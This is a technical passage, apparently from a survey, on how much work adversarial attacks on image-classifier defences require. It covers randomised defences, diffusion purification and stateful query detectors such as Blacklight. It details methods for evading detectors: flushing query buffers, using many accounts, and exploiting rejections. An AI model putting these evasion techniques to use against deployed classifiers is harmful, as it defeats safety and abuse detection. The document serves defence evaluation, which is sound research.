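An attacker can resubmit the same image to a random defence until it gives a wrong answer. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Suppose that a fixed defence and a random one both classify 90% of attacked images correctly on the first try. The fixed defence gives the same answers however often the attacker tries, so it still gets 90% right. If each image has a 10% chance of fooling the random defence on each try, the attacker will succeed with 65% of the images within ten tries and with 90% within 22.

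Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. In one test, researchers ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and used the results to simulate repeated submissions. Under repeated attack, the version that drew fresh noise for each submission was less robust than the version with fixed noise, even when each answer used 100 copies, as in the original design.

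Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, but an attacker with a copy of a fixed defence can again check examples offline. A defender could try to prevent both this and repeated submissions of the same image by using a secret key and the image's contents to choose the detector, so that an identical image always gets the same answer. The attacker could then get a new draw of the detector by changing one pixel by one brightness level.

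The nag factor assumes that submitting an image takes little effort and carries no risk. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) discusses an earlier evaluation that typically allowed ten tries, assuming the service would then block the attacker, as a login page might. An example with a 1.3% chance of success per try has a 12% chance of succeeding within ten tries, and one with a 30% chance per try has a 97% chance. *DiffBreak* points out that attackers can retry as often as they like where a system keeps no record of earlier submissions, and gives spam and phishing as examples. Someone trying to fool a passport gate, however, may be arrested after the first failure.

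### Purification with diffusion models

The best-studied slow defence tries to remove the perturbation instead of detecting it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) proposed DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image to drown out the perturbation, then restores the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise a little at a time. Adding more noise drowns out more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the image. In one test in *ADBM* (2024), raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 increased accuracy under attack from 42.16% to 49.02%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

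A white-box attacker needs a gradient through the whole purification process. A purifier that removes the noise in 100 steps runs the diffusion network 100 times per image, and the usual way of computing a gradient stores the intermediate results of every run, which can take more memory than a graphics card has. The DiffPure paper instead used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and needs much less memory.

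The adjoint method gave poor gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a version of the purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. If the real purifier takes 100 steps and the substitute takes 10, each gradient takes about a tenth of the computation.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, kept all the steps but saved only the image after each one. They then worked backwards one step at a time, recomputing that step's intermediate results and discarding them after use. This cut memory use to less than a tenth. Each step has to run forward twice, so if a forward and a backward pass take equal computation, each gradient takes about 50% more computation. They also added a second loss that drives the half-restored images away from a correct restoration.

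The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed under attacks that could alter each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. GDMP is another diffusion purifier. The last row comes from *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025), which applied the adjoint method separately to each of 100 steps instead of once to the whole process.

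| Evaluation | Purifier | Accuracy with the earlier gradients | Accuracy with the new gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffPure | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| Yeh and colleagues | DiffPure | 76.56% | 64.06% |

Kassis and colleagues then found errors in the earlier attack programs. In some, rounding probably made the diffusion network run at slightly different noise levels on the forward and backward passes. They also ran up to 128 purifications in parallel at each step, whereas earlier attacks ran a few in sequence. This change and stopping at the first success made the attack up to 41 times faster. Much of that speedup may be shorter waiting time, since running purifications in parallel doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Accuracy fell below 17.19% when they counted an attack as successful if any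 one of several purifications failed, which in effect lets the attacker resubmit the same input.

Researchers disagree about how attackers should handle the purifier's randomness, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all of it weakens the attack. For example, if half of the purifications give a gradient that brightens a pixel and half give one that darkens it, the average gradient is close to zero however many samples the attacker takes. They report that their alternative works well within 10 to 30 steps. Kassis and colleagues, however, found that ordinary gradient attacks did better once the gradients were correct, and that special adjustments like this one hindered them.

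Some of DiffPure's apparent strength came from being tested with weak attacks. Lucas and colleagues ran one attack on DiffPure, which draws fresh noise every time, and on versions that reused noise. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy, a version with one fixed noise pattern kept 67%, and a version that alternated between two kept 83%. A version with three patterns did as well as the original. An attacker who knows the three patterns can average over all of them with three times the computation, so randomness alone can't greatly increase the computation needed to beat that version.

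It is harder to say how much the attacker's work fell, because these evaluations mostly report accuracy after an attack of fixed length. The figures from Kang and colleagues allow a rough estimate. DiffPure's accuracy on clean images was 89.02%, so the earlier attack made it misclassify another 18.4% of images and the new one another 42.1%. An attacker who could use any image would need fewer than half as many attempts per success with the new attack, though the total reduction in work also depends on how long each attempt takes.

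### A defence designed to be slow to attack

Yeh and colleagues explicitly aimed to make attacks take longer. Their defence purifies each image along two paths, one starting from the submitted image and the other from a recoloured copy. Along the first path, an extra network pushes the image further from the boundary between classes than the original was. The system then uses the colours from the first path to correct the image from the second. A white-box attacker has to compute gradients through both paths.

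An attack that combined BPDA with averaging took 593 seconds per image against DiffPure and 6,881 seconds against the new defence, 11.6 times as long. PGD with averaging took 3,633 seconds against DiffPure and 22,722 seconds against the new defence, 6.3 times as long. Both ratios compare two defended systems, so neither is a work factor. Yeh and colleagues give no attack time for the undefended classifier.

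These times are also for a single attempt, which may fail. The BPDA attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, so an attacker who could use any image would spend about 1.4 hours per success. PGD, which takes longer but succeeds more often, would take 2 hours. Against the new defence, BPDA would take 17.6 hours per success and PGD 13.5, so a sensible attacker would switch to PGD and spend about nine times as long per success as against DiffPure.

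In a smaller timing test in the same paper, using four images on one graphics card, the attack took 2,509 seconds against DiffPure and 7,517 seconds against the new defence, about three times as long. The paper doesn't explain why this ratio is so much smaller than 11.6.

The accuracy results are also less impressive than they look. The new defence kept 93.75% accuracy under the attack of Kang and colleagues, but Yeh and colleagues explain that this attack targets only one of the two paths. PGD with averaging lowered accuracy to 53.12%, compared with 46.88% for DiffPure. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the defence because their gradients are approximate. Better gradients greatly weakened DiffPure and could well do the same to this defence.

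### Whether the attacker's cost grows faster than the defender's

A slow defence also takes more computation for the defender. In the four-image test, the new defence took 73 seconds to purify the images, about twice as long as DiffPure. The ratio of attack time to defence time rose from 71 to 103, but the purification time varied by 34 seconds between runs, so some of that increase may be due to chance. According to the paper's analysis, a second path will double the computation for both attacker and defender, leaving the ratio unchanged.

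Adding denoising steps doesn't help the defender much either. According to Yeh and colleagues, the defender's computation grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while the computation for an attack with the adjoint method grows as T · log₂T. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 would therefore multiply the defender's computation by 10 and the attacker's by 15. With the method of Kang and colleagues, the attacker's computation also grows in proportion to T, so the defender loses even that small advantage. With Lee and Kim's shorter substitute, the attacker's computation may grow more slowly than the defender's.

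Purifying four images takes 73 seconds, so a service that purified a million images a day would need more than 200 graphics cards running all the time. An attacker who spent 6,881 seconds on each of a hundred images would need one card for eight days, assuming the 6,881 seconds was measured on a single card.

Random defences also require more computation from the defender, because their outputs vary for honest users too. If a detector's alarm score for the same image typically varies by 0.5 between runs, and the defender wants to reduce that to 0.1, the system has to average m = 25 runs for every image. If the defender doubles the noise to hinder attackers, m rises to 100. If the noise in the gradients also doubles, the attacker needs four times as many samples for the same accuracy, so both sides need four times as much computation.

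Taking a majority vote over several runs can make resubmission less effective. Suppose an image fools a single run 30% of the time, so the attacker needs 3.3 submissions on average. With a majority vote over 11 runs, the chance of success falls to 7.8% and the average rises to 13 submissions. With 101 runs, the average is more than 70,000. The defender's computation grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the number of submissions grows roughly exponentially, much as the work of searching for a cipher key grows with the key's length.

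That growth occurs only if the image fools fewer than half of the runs. If the attacker finds an image that fools 70% of runs, a vote over 11 runs gives the wrong answer 92% of the time, so the vote makes the attack easier. The attacker can search for such an image offline by averaging gradients over single runs, without simulating the vote.

Kassis and colleagues found that majority voting partly protected diffusion purifiers against standard attacks, which tend to make large changes to individual pixels. They also found that perturbations that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels defeated the purifiers even with majority voting.

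## Detectors that watch a series of queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a detector that checks a series of queries for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial example, instead of judging each image on its own. Researchers call such a detector stateful because it keeps a record of past queries. It is useful only against black-box attackers, because someone with a copy of the model can search on their own computer without sending queries to the service.

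### How a black-box attack finds its direction

A black-box attacker can't compute a gradient but can estimate one. In the NES attack (short for natural evolution strategies), the attacker adds n different patterns of faint random noise, u₁ to uₙ, to the current image x. They submit the noisy copies, work out the loss L from each answer, and calculate

g = (1/σn) · [L(x + σu₁) · u₁ + … + L(x + σuₙ) · uₙ]

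where σ is the strength of the noise. Patterns that raised the loss get more weight, so g points roughly in the direction in which the loss rises. The attacker moves the image a small step that way and starts again.

If the service returns only a label, the attacker must also estimate each score by submitting many slightly different copies and counting how many receive the label the attacker wants. The default settings used 4 noise patterns with 50 copies each, or 200 queries per step. The boundary attack instead starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, using queries to check that the label stays wrong.

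Each of these queries may look like an ordinary photograph with a little noise, but the queries are unusually similar to one another. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive queries in three attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of images.

### The detector of 2019

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector keeps a buffer of recent queries for each account. It stores each image as 256 numbers, produced by a small neural network called the encoder. The encoder is trained to give similar numbers to an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different numbers to unrelated images. Without the encoder, an attacker could hide the similarity between queries by rotating each one slightly, which changes most of the pixel values but not what the picture shows.

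When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries in the buffer and averages their distances from the new one. It flags the query if the average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if someone submitted them all in random order. After an alarm, the service closes the account and clears the buffer.

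The detector was tested on a service that returns only labels. The attacker had to get a particular wrong label while changing each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. The standard NES attack always succeeded, but it took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The boundary attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Both attacks triggered about one detection for every 51 queries, the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

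Chen and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the detector. In one method, called query blinding, the attacker alters each image before submitting it, so that the queries look less alike but should still get the same labels. Random brightness changes gave a success rate of 55% with 264 detections. The best version used a neural network trained to redraw each image in many ways without changing its label. It succeeded on 76% of images, with an average of 13,400 queries and 97 detections, or one detection per 138 queries. The same attack triggered 12 detections against a detector that compared raw pixels instead of the encoder's summaries.

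### From 97 detections to $1,500

Chen and colleagues calculated what it would cost to run this attack from a single account without ever being detected. They assumed that the attacker somehow knows when the next query will trigger a detection. Just before sending that query, the attacker has to clear the earlier ones from the buffer.

If the buffer keeps every query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 100 hours to avoid each detection, so avoiding 97 detections takes 9,700 hours, or about 404 days.

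If the buffer keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can clear it by submitting 10,000 unrelated images. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries. At the time, Google's image-recognition service charged $1.50 per thousand queries, so the attack would cost $1,455 (the paper rounds this to $1,500). That is about 72 times the $20.10 that 13,400 queries would cost without the detector.

The defender's storage costs very little. Google allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, or 10.8 million in 100 hours. Storing summaries of all these queries would take 5.5 gigabytes, which cost 14 cents a month at the time. An ordinary user's queries would take up far less space.

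Since the service runs the model, what the detector uses up is the attacker's time, money or supply of accounts, not their computation.

### What the ratio of 75 depends on

The price per query affects the $1,500 but not the ratio. If the buffer holds N queries and the attack can make q between detections, the ratio is N/q, which here is 10,000/138, or about 72. Doubling the buffer would double the ratio, although harmless images would also be more likely to resemble one another in a larger buffer, so the defender might have to lower the threshold. The ratio therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of buffer size as well as on how well the detector works.

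The comparison must also account for different success rates. The average of 97 detections covers only successful attacks, and 24% of attempts failed. If failed attempts take as many queries as successful ones, an attacker who can use any image that works pays about $1,900 per success. Without the detector, the boundary attack succeeded every time at a cost of about $22, so the cost ratio becomes 87.

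Knowing when the detector will fire is a big advantage. An attacker who doesn't know this can still avoid detection by clearing the buffer after every 50 queries, since the detector can't fire any sooner, but this takes about 268 clearings and costs about $4,000. The attacker could try to infer the encoder's behaviour from which queries get accounts closed, but Chen and colleagues estimate that each closed account reveals only about 5.6 bits of information, and they expect this approach to take thousands of accounts.

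Better attacks have since reduced the cost. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, ran HopSkipJump, a newer attack that needs only labels, and it took about 1,000 queries. An attacker using it could clear the buffer after every 50 queries for about $300 in total, without knowing when the detector will fire. With a 100-hour buffer, the wait would be less than three months. But the same attack costs only about $1.50 without the detector, so the ratio rises to about 200. The detector is now much cheaper to evade, yet its work factor is higher. (The comparison is rough because HopSkipJump limited the L2 size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel.)

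The calculation also treats the queries that clear the buffer as wasted, but an attacker who wants many adversarial examples can use them for other attacks. Queries for attacking a picture of a truck are unrelated to those for attacking a picture of a frog, so each set can help push the other out of the buffer. About 72 attacks could share a buffer of 10,000 queries, with each contributing 138. Together they would need about 970,000 queries, or $20 per attack, the same as without the detector. With a 100-hour buffer, each attack would still take over a year, but thousands could run at the same time. The high cost therefore applies mainly to attackers who want a few particular images, or want them soon.

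Some attackers don't need a series of queries. An attacker who crafts an adversarial example on a substitute model can submit only the finished image, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding a separate defence against such attacks. An attacker who will accept any misclassified image can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes about 13 tries because the classifier was 92% accurate.

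### Paying with accounts instead

The assumption of a single account matters most. An attacker with many accounts doesn't need to clear the buffer, because a new account starts with an empty one. If each query costs p, each account costs a, and the attack uses Q queries and F accounts, the total is

cost = p · Q + a · F

The best attack of 2019 used 13,400 queries and about 97 accounts, so the attacker pays $20 for the queries plus the price of the accounts.

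| Price of an account | Total cost | Ratio to $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $30 | 1.5 |
| $1 | $117 | 6 |
| $10 | $990 | 49 |

Buying accounts is cheaper than clearing the buffer if each account costs less than about $15, and it avoids the wait of over a year. An attacker who stops using each account before it triggers a detection can use it again later, which spreads the cost of the accounts over many adversarial examples.

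Chen and colleagues expected that opening an account would require something like a valid credit card or phone number. Later papers mostly assume that attackers can create accounts for almost nothing. Feng and colleagues found that attackers also needed fewer accounts than before. HopSkipJump used 21, including one to test whether the service closes accounts and keeps a separate buffer for each. SurFree, another attack that needs only labels, used three, but it accepts any wrong label.

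A defender could close accounts after fewer similar queries, but more honest users would lose their accounts. Even if each harmless query has only a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, independent of the others, a customer who submits 1,000 harmless images has a 63% chance of losing their account when every alarm closes one.

### One memory for all accounts

Blacklight removes the advantage of having many accounts by comparing each query with those from every user. To do this quickly, it rounds the pixel values, arranges them in a row, and converts short overlapping stretches into hashes, numbers that reveal nothing useful about the pixels. A secret value, which changes whenever its memory resets, prevents attackers from calculating the hashes. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes per image and flags a query if more than 25 of them match those of an earlier query.

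Blacklight rejects flagged queries instead of closing accounts, so a false alarm does less harm. Li, Shan and colleagues tested it against five attacks, each allowed up to 100,000 queries, and none succeeded. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged between 69% and 99.6% of the queries in an attack. The 2019 detector flagged less than 2%, because it starts again after each detection. Between 78% and 100% of attackers who continued against that detector with new accounts eventually succeeded.

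Blacklight's memory has to reset from time to time, and Li, Shan and colleagues assumed a daily reset. An attacker could stop at the first rejection and continue after the reset. The fastest such attack, using HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, took an average of 1,125 queries, compared with a median of 957 without Blacklight, but it needed 1,092 resets, or three years. Blacklight adds few queries, but it turns an attack that could take less than a minute at Google's old rate limit into one that takes years.

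### Learning from rejections

Feng and colleagues avoid the wait with Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which uses Blacklight's responses to adjust an existing attack. Each rejection or answer reveals whether the query was too similar to an earlier one.

The attacker first uses a binary search to find the weakest noise that the service usually accepts, because stronger noise makes the estimated gradient less accurate. They submit small batches of noisy images, increasing the noise if the service rejects too many and reducing it otherwise. They then run the attack with the chosen noise and replace any rejected query with a new random one. OARS adjusts the size of the attack's steps in a similar way.

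The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The standard query counts are from attacks they split between accounts to evade the 2019 detector, minus about 50 queries for the initial test. The last column is the number of queries needed with OARS divided by the standard count.

| Attack | Standard queries | Accounts needed against the 2019 detector | Success against Blacklight, standard → OARS | Queries with OARS | Ratio |
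|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (uses scores, chosen label) | 811 | 18 | 0% → 99% | 1,540 | 1.9 |
| Square (uses scores, any wrong label) | 17 | 2 | 0% → 93% | 218 | 13 |
| HopSkipJump (labels only, chosen label) | 1,013 | 21 | 0% → 82% | 1,615 | 1.6 |
| QEBA (labels only, chosen label) | 898 | 19 | 0% → 98% | 1,294 | 1.4 |
| SurFree (labels only, any wrong label) | 96 | 3 | 0% → 81% | 145 | 1.5 |
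| Boundary (labels only, any wrong label) | 630 | 14 | 0% → 98% | 3,302 | 5.2 |

Feng and colleagues stress that the extra queries cost little. By their estimate, NES takes about 900 queries without a defence and 1,500 against Blacklight, which adds less than a dollar. The relative increase is much larger for Square because it needs so few queries without a defence, but the 218 queries it needs against Blacklight still cost only about 33 cents. Tuning OARS for a new dataset took about 1,000 queries and less than 15 minutes, and the attacker does this only once.

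These query counts include only successful attacks. Leaving out failures matters more on ImageNet, where HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded on half the images, using an average of 27,620 queries on each of those. Feng and colleagues put the extra cost at about $18. But if each failure used the full budget of 100,000 queries, an attacker who could use any image would need about 128,000 queries per success, costing roughly $190.

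A stricter threshold for Blacklight raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Square succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with PIHA, another detector that compares hashes. The service could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but then an attacker might get a wrong label just by submitting an unaltered image twice.

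### When some queries cost more than others

OARS works partly by provoking rejections, so it would be much harder to carry out if each rejection had consequences for the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied a similar problem with classifiers that look for malware or harmful content. When such a classifier flags a query as bad, the service may slow down or suspend the account. They designed attacks that made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but some of these attacks needed many more queries in total.

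*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. Suppose an attack reduces the number of flagged queries from 500 to 100 but adds a million unflagged ones. At $1.50 per thousand, the extra queries cost $1,500, so the attacker saves money only if each flagged query costs more than $3.75. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. A rate limit or a human investigation could then stop the attack, however much the attacker was willing to pay for queries.

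### Newer detectors and attacks

Since OARS can keep each query just different enough from the others, newer detectors examine the whole series. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack produces a distinctive tree, with queries clustered around one image, then around the next. The detector reduced the success rate of OARS to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, at a false-positive rate of 0.04%. But OARS was designed to beat detectors that compare individual queries. An attacker who knew about the tree could try to disguise it, for instance by adding queries that link unrelated branches, and it is unclear how many extra queries that would take.

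Attacks on Blacklight have also improved. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that adds randomness to its queries so that their hashes rarely match. The paper counts an attack as a failure if Blacklight detects it even once, and reports a detection rate of 0%.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found another way past Blacklight. Its hashes are a quick approximation of how similar two images are, so an attacker can make nearly identical images with different hashes. This takes far fewer test queries than OARS. Their own detector hides more of its randomness and also checks how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores in an attack tend to be related. Lee, Fang and Chang expect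 no such relationship in the scores for ordinary security-camera footage, even though its frames look alike.

Lee and colleagues report that their detector caught up to 100% of attacks and was robust against OARS, with a false-positive rate of up to 6%. That is 60 times the rate Chen and colleagues allowed, although the two rates may not be directly comparable because Lee and colleagues classify sequences of queries. Closing an account after every alarm would shut out many honest users, but if the service only rejected the flagged queries, the attacker could keep testing what gets through.

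## Why the measured cost may overstate the true cost

Blacklight withstood attacks of up to 100,000 queries in 2020, but three years later the OARS version of NES usually beat it with about 1,540. An estimate that attackers needed at least 100,000 queries would have been about 65 times too high.

### From a measurement to a claim about attackers

A defender who wants to rely on a high work factor needs an argument like this:

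1. The cheapest known attack on the defended system costs W times the baseline.
2. No cheaper attack exists, or at least nobody will find one while the system is in use.
3. So attackers will have to pay W times the baseline.

Researchers can measure how much work known attacks take by running them. They often measure it badly, but more careful measurement can fix that. The conclusion that a detector is hard to evade depends mostly on a second claim, that nobody will find an attack that takes less work. That claim is much harder to support because it covers attacks nobody has written yet.

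Let C_known be the cost of the cheapest known attack on the defended system, and C_min the cost of the cheapest possible one. Every known attack is also a possible attack, so

C_min ≤ C_known

A measurement therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum work an attacker must do. If the baseline is 10 gradient computations and the best known attack on the defended system takes 2,000, the measured work factor is 200. If the baseline is correct, the true ratio could be anything from 1 to 200.

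The baseline is also an upper bound, so an attack that breaks the undefended classifier with less work would raise the ratio. But the baseline is usually less overstated, because some undefended classifiers fail after a single gradient computation and researchers have been attacking ordinary image classifiers for more than a decade. A new detector has often been tested only against the attacks its designers thought of.

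Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same imbalance for defences in general. An attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there isn't one. A single attack that takes little work is therefore enough to prove that a system is easy to beat, but testing more attacks that take a lot of work can never prove that it is hard to beat. Tramèr and colleagues add an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A detector could therefore have a very high work factor against every attack in a standard test and still be easy to beat with a different one.

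If ten experienced researchers each spend a month on a detector and none finds an easier attack, such an attack is less likely to exist than if nobody had looked. It is hard to say how much less likely, because nobody has a good model of a creative attacker. Experimenters can control an attacker's budget and access to the model, but not which attacks other people will invent later. Measuring a work factor with a fixed set of attacks means assuming that real attackers will stay within that set, but they have good reason to look for easier attacks outside it.

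### Gradients that mislead the attack

Gradient masking is a common reason the measured cost is too high. A defence that masks gradients makes them useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on masking. In some, an operation such as rounding removed the gradient or made it wrong. In others, the gradient changed randomly between runs, or the computation was so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

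Athalye and colleagues replaced missing gradients with those of a differentiable substitute (BPDA) and averaged random ones. For very long computations, they changed what the attacker searches over. For example, if a defence repeatedly adjusts each image until it looks typical of the training data, the attacker can restrict the search to images that already look typical. The defence leaves these images unchanged, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the adjustments.

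These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. One of the six was a detector of adversarial examples, and the new attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5%.

Masking raises the measured work factor because the standard attack wastes most of its steps. Suppose an attack with a useless gradient finds an evading example only by chance, after 50,000 steps, while an attack with a good substitute gradient needs 200. If the baseline is 10 steps of the same size, the measured work factor falls from 5,000 to 20. The work factor may stay above 1 even with a good substitute gradient. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, and their own attacks took between 100 and 10,000. They report how often their attacks succeeded but not how much computation they saved, so the true work factors of these defences remain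 unknown.

They also list warning signs that an attack is weaker than it should be:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.
- Some attacks still fail when the perturbation has no limit at all.

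An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should succeed against a detector nearly every time, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a truck with an ordinary photograph of a cat. The classifier will usually label it "cat", and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% will accept about 99% of such photographs. A much lower success rate means that the search is missing examples that exist.

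Some of the white-box results described earlier look suspicious by these standards. The success rate of Miller and colleagues' attack peaked at about 25% instead of rising steadily with perturbation size. In Li and colleagues' tests, an attacker who would accept any wrong label succeeded on 1.4% of images, while one who needed a particular wrong label succeeded on all of them. Even an attack that passes all these checks can take far more effort than necessary, because the checks don't cover every way a search can fail.

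### Thirteen defences attacked again

In 2017 hardly any researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about a third did so in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check whether better testing had made the reported results more reliable, they re-attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Every defence was weaker than its designers had reported.

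The thirteen defences aren't a random sample, since Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas. But they chose them before running their attacks and reported every result. For twelve of the thirteen, the designers agreed that the new attacks worked.

The new attacks used only methods that other researchers had already published. The designers could have used the same methods, and they knew their own defences well and had tried to beat them, but they lacked the right idea about how to combine the methods. Nobody can tell from a failed attack how close the attacker was to having that idea.

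#### A trade-off that applied to one attack

One of the thirteen, the detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019), shows how convincing the evidence for a high cost can be. As described earlier, it tests every image with random noise and with an attack of its own. An adversarial example that has only just crossed into the wrong class tends to fail the noise test. If the attacker pushes it further in, it passes the noise test but fails the other, because the detector's attack needs too many steps to change its label again.

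Yu and colleagues built an adaptive attack whose loss has a term for each goal, and tested it on ImageNet. The table shows how often each test, set to a false-positive rate of 20%, caught the attack at different learning rates, which determine the size of the attack's steps.

| Learning rate | Caught by the noise test | Caught by the step-count test | Caught by the full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
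| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing one test, it got worse at passing the other. (The full detector used a separate threshold setting, so it sometimes caught fewer images than one of its parts did alone.) Even in the worst case, the detector caught 49% of the attacks, whereas feature squeezing caught almost none. Giving the attack more steps made little difference. Yu and colleagues concluded that white-box attackers face a "fundamental trade-off". They claimed only that the detector "raises the bar for any potential adversary", not that it was unbeatable.

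Tramèr and colleagues found two problems with the attack. Its loss combined four terms, which made it hard to minimise. The program also left out the part of PGD that keeps only the sign of the gradient. When a classifier is confident, the raw gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is undecided, so some steps barely moved the image.

Their own attack, the search described earlier through mixtures of an adversarial example and the original image, didn't use the combined loss. It reduced accuracy to below 1% with no detections on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The trade-off came from the attack that Yu and colleagues had used, and other attackers didn't have to face it.

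Even when a researcher has the right idea for an attack, an inefficient implementation can greatly overstate the work it requires. Some images needed a mixture containing less than one part in 10,000 of the adversarial example. Finding such a mixture by trying evenly spaced proportions would take more than 10,000 runs of the detector, while a binary search takes about 14. For those images, measuring only the first method would overstate the number of runs needed by a factor of about 700.

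#### Evidence that an attack is close to the best

This detector's step-count test had the same missing sign as the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect it would have worked better without that mistake. The detector's failure therefore doesn't show that every detector of its kind is easy to beat.

They also explain why they doubted that anyone would do much better against the defence with one detector per class, which still correctly classified or rejected 11% of attacked images. The defence was simple and showed no signs of masking, their attack was simple enough that a mistake in it was unlikely, and more steps and restarts barely improved the attack. Such arguments support a high work factor better than a single long attack that failed, though they still depend on the judgement of the people making them.

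A stronger attack may also take more computation. Another of the thirteen defences, ME-Net, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. PGD with 200 steps reduced one version's accuracy to 35%. Averaging 40 gradients at each step reduced it to 15%, but took about 40 times as much computation per image. The original test had overstated the defence's accuracy, but these results don't show whether it had also overstated the computation needed for each successful attack.

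### What a robust detector would imply

Researchers can sometimes tell that a claim about a detector is implausible without designing an attack. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector could be used to build a robust classifier, although a very slow one.

Suppose a system labels an original image correctly. For every altered version within distance ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that withstands perturbations of up to ε/2:

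1. Run the system on the image received. If the system accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the system rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 of it until you find one that the system accepts. Return the label of that image.

For example, let ε be 8 brightness levels, and suppose an attacker has changed a photograph of a truck by up to 4 levels per pixel. The system accepts the original photograph, which is within 4 levels of the received image, so the search will always find an accepted image. Any image it finds is also within 4 levels of the received image, and therefore within 8 levels of the original. The system never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be "truck".

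Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The new classifier is slow because it has to search the altered versions of an image. With a limit of 4 levels, a CIFAR-10 image can have up to 9³⁰⁷² of them. A gradient search would be much faster, but it might miss the accepted images, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

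#### Twelve claims that looked too strong

The construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that this matters because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. If a detector's reported results imply a slow classifier far better than any researchers have built, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough or the results are wrong.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and compared them with the best robust classifiers available in 2022. For 12 of the detectors, the claims implied a classifier much more robust than any of these. Where a paper didn't report robust accuracy, he calculated a minimum by subtracting every kind of error from 100%. One detector, published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021, missed at most 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged at most 20% of clean images, and its classifier had an error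 rate of 5%. That implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 limit of 4. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that limit.

Miller and colleagues' detector is also among the 12. Their white-box attack succeeded on about 25% of images at an L2 perturbation of 2.9, for a robust accuracy of 75%. By Tramèr's argument, this would give a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that perturbation, 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. It is much more likely that the attack was weak than that the detector was this robust.

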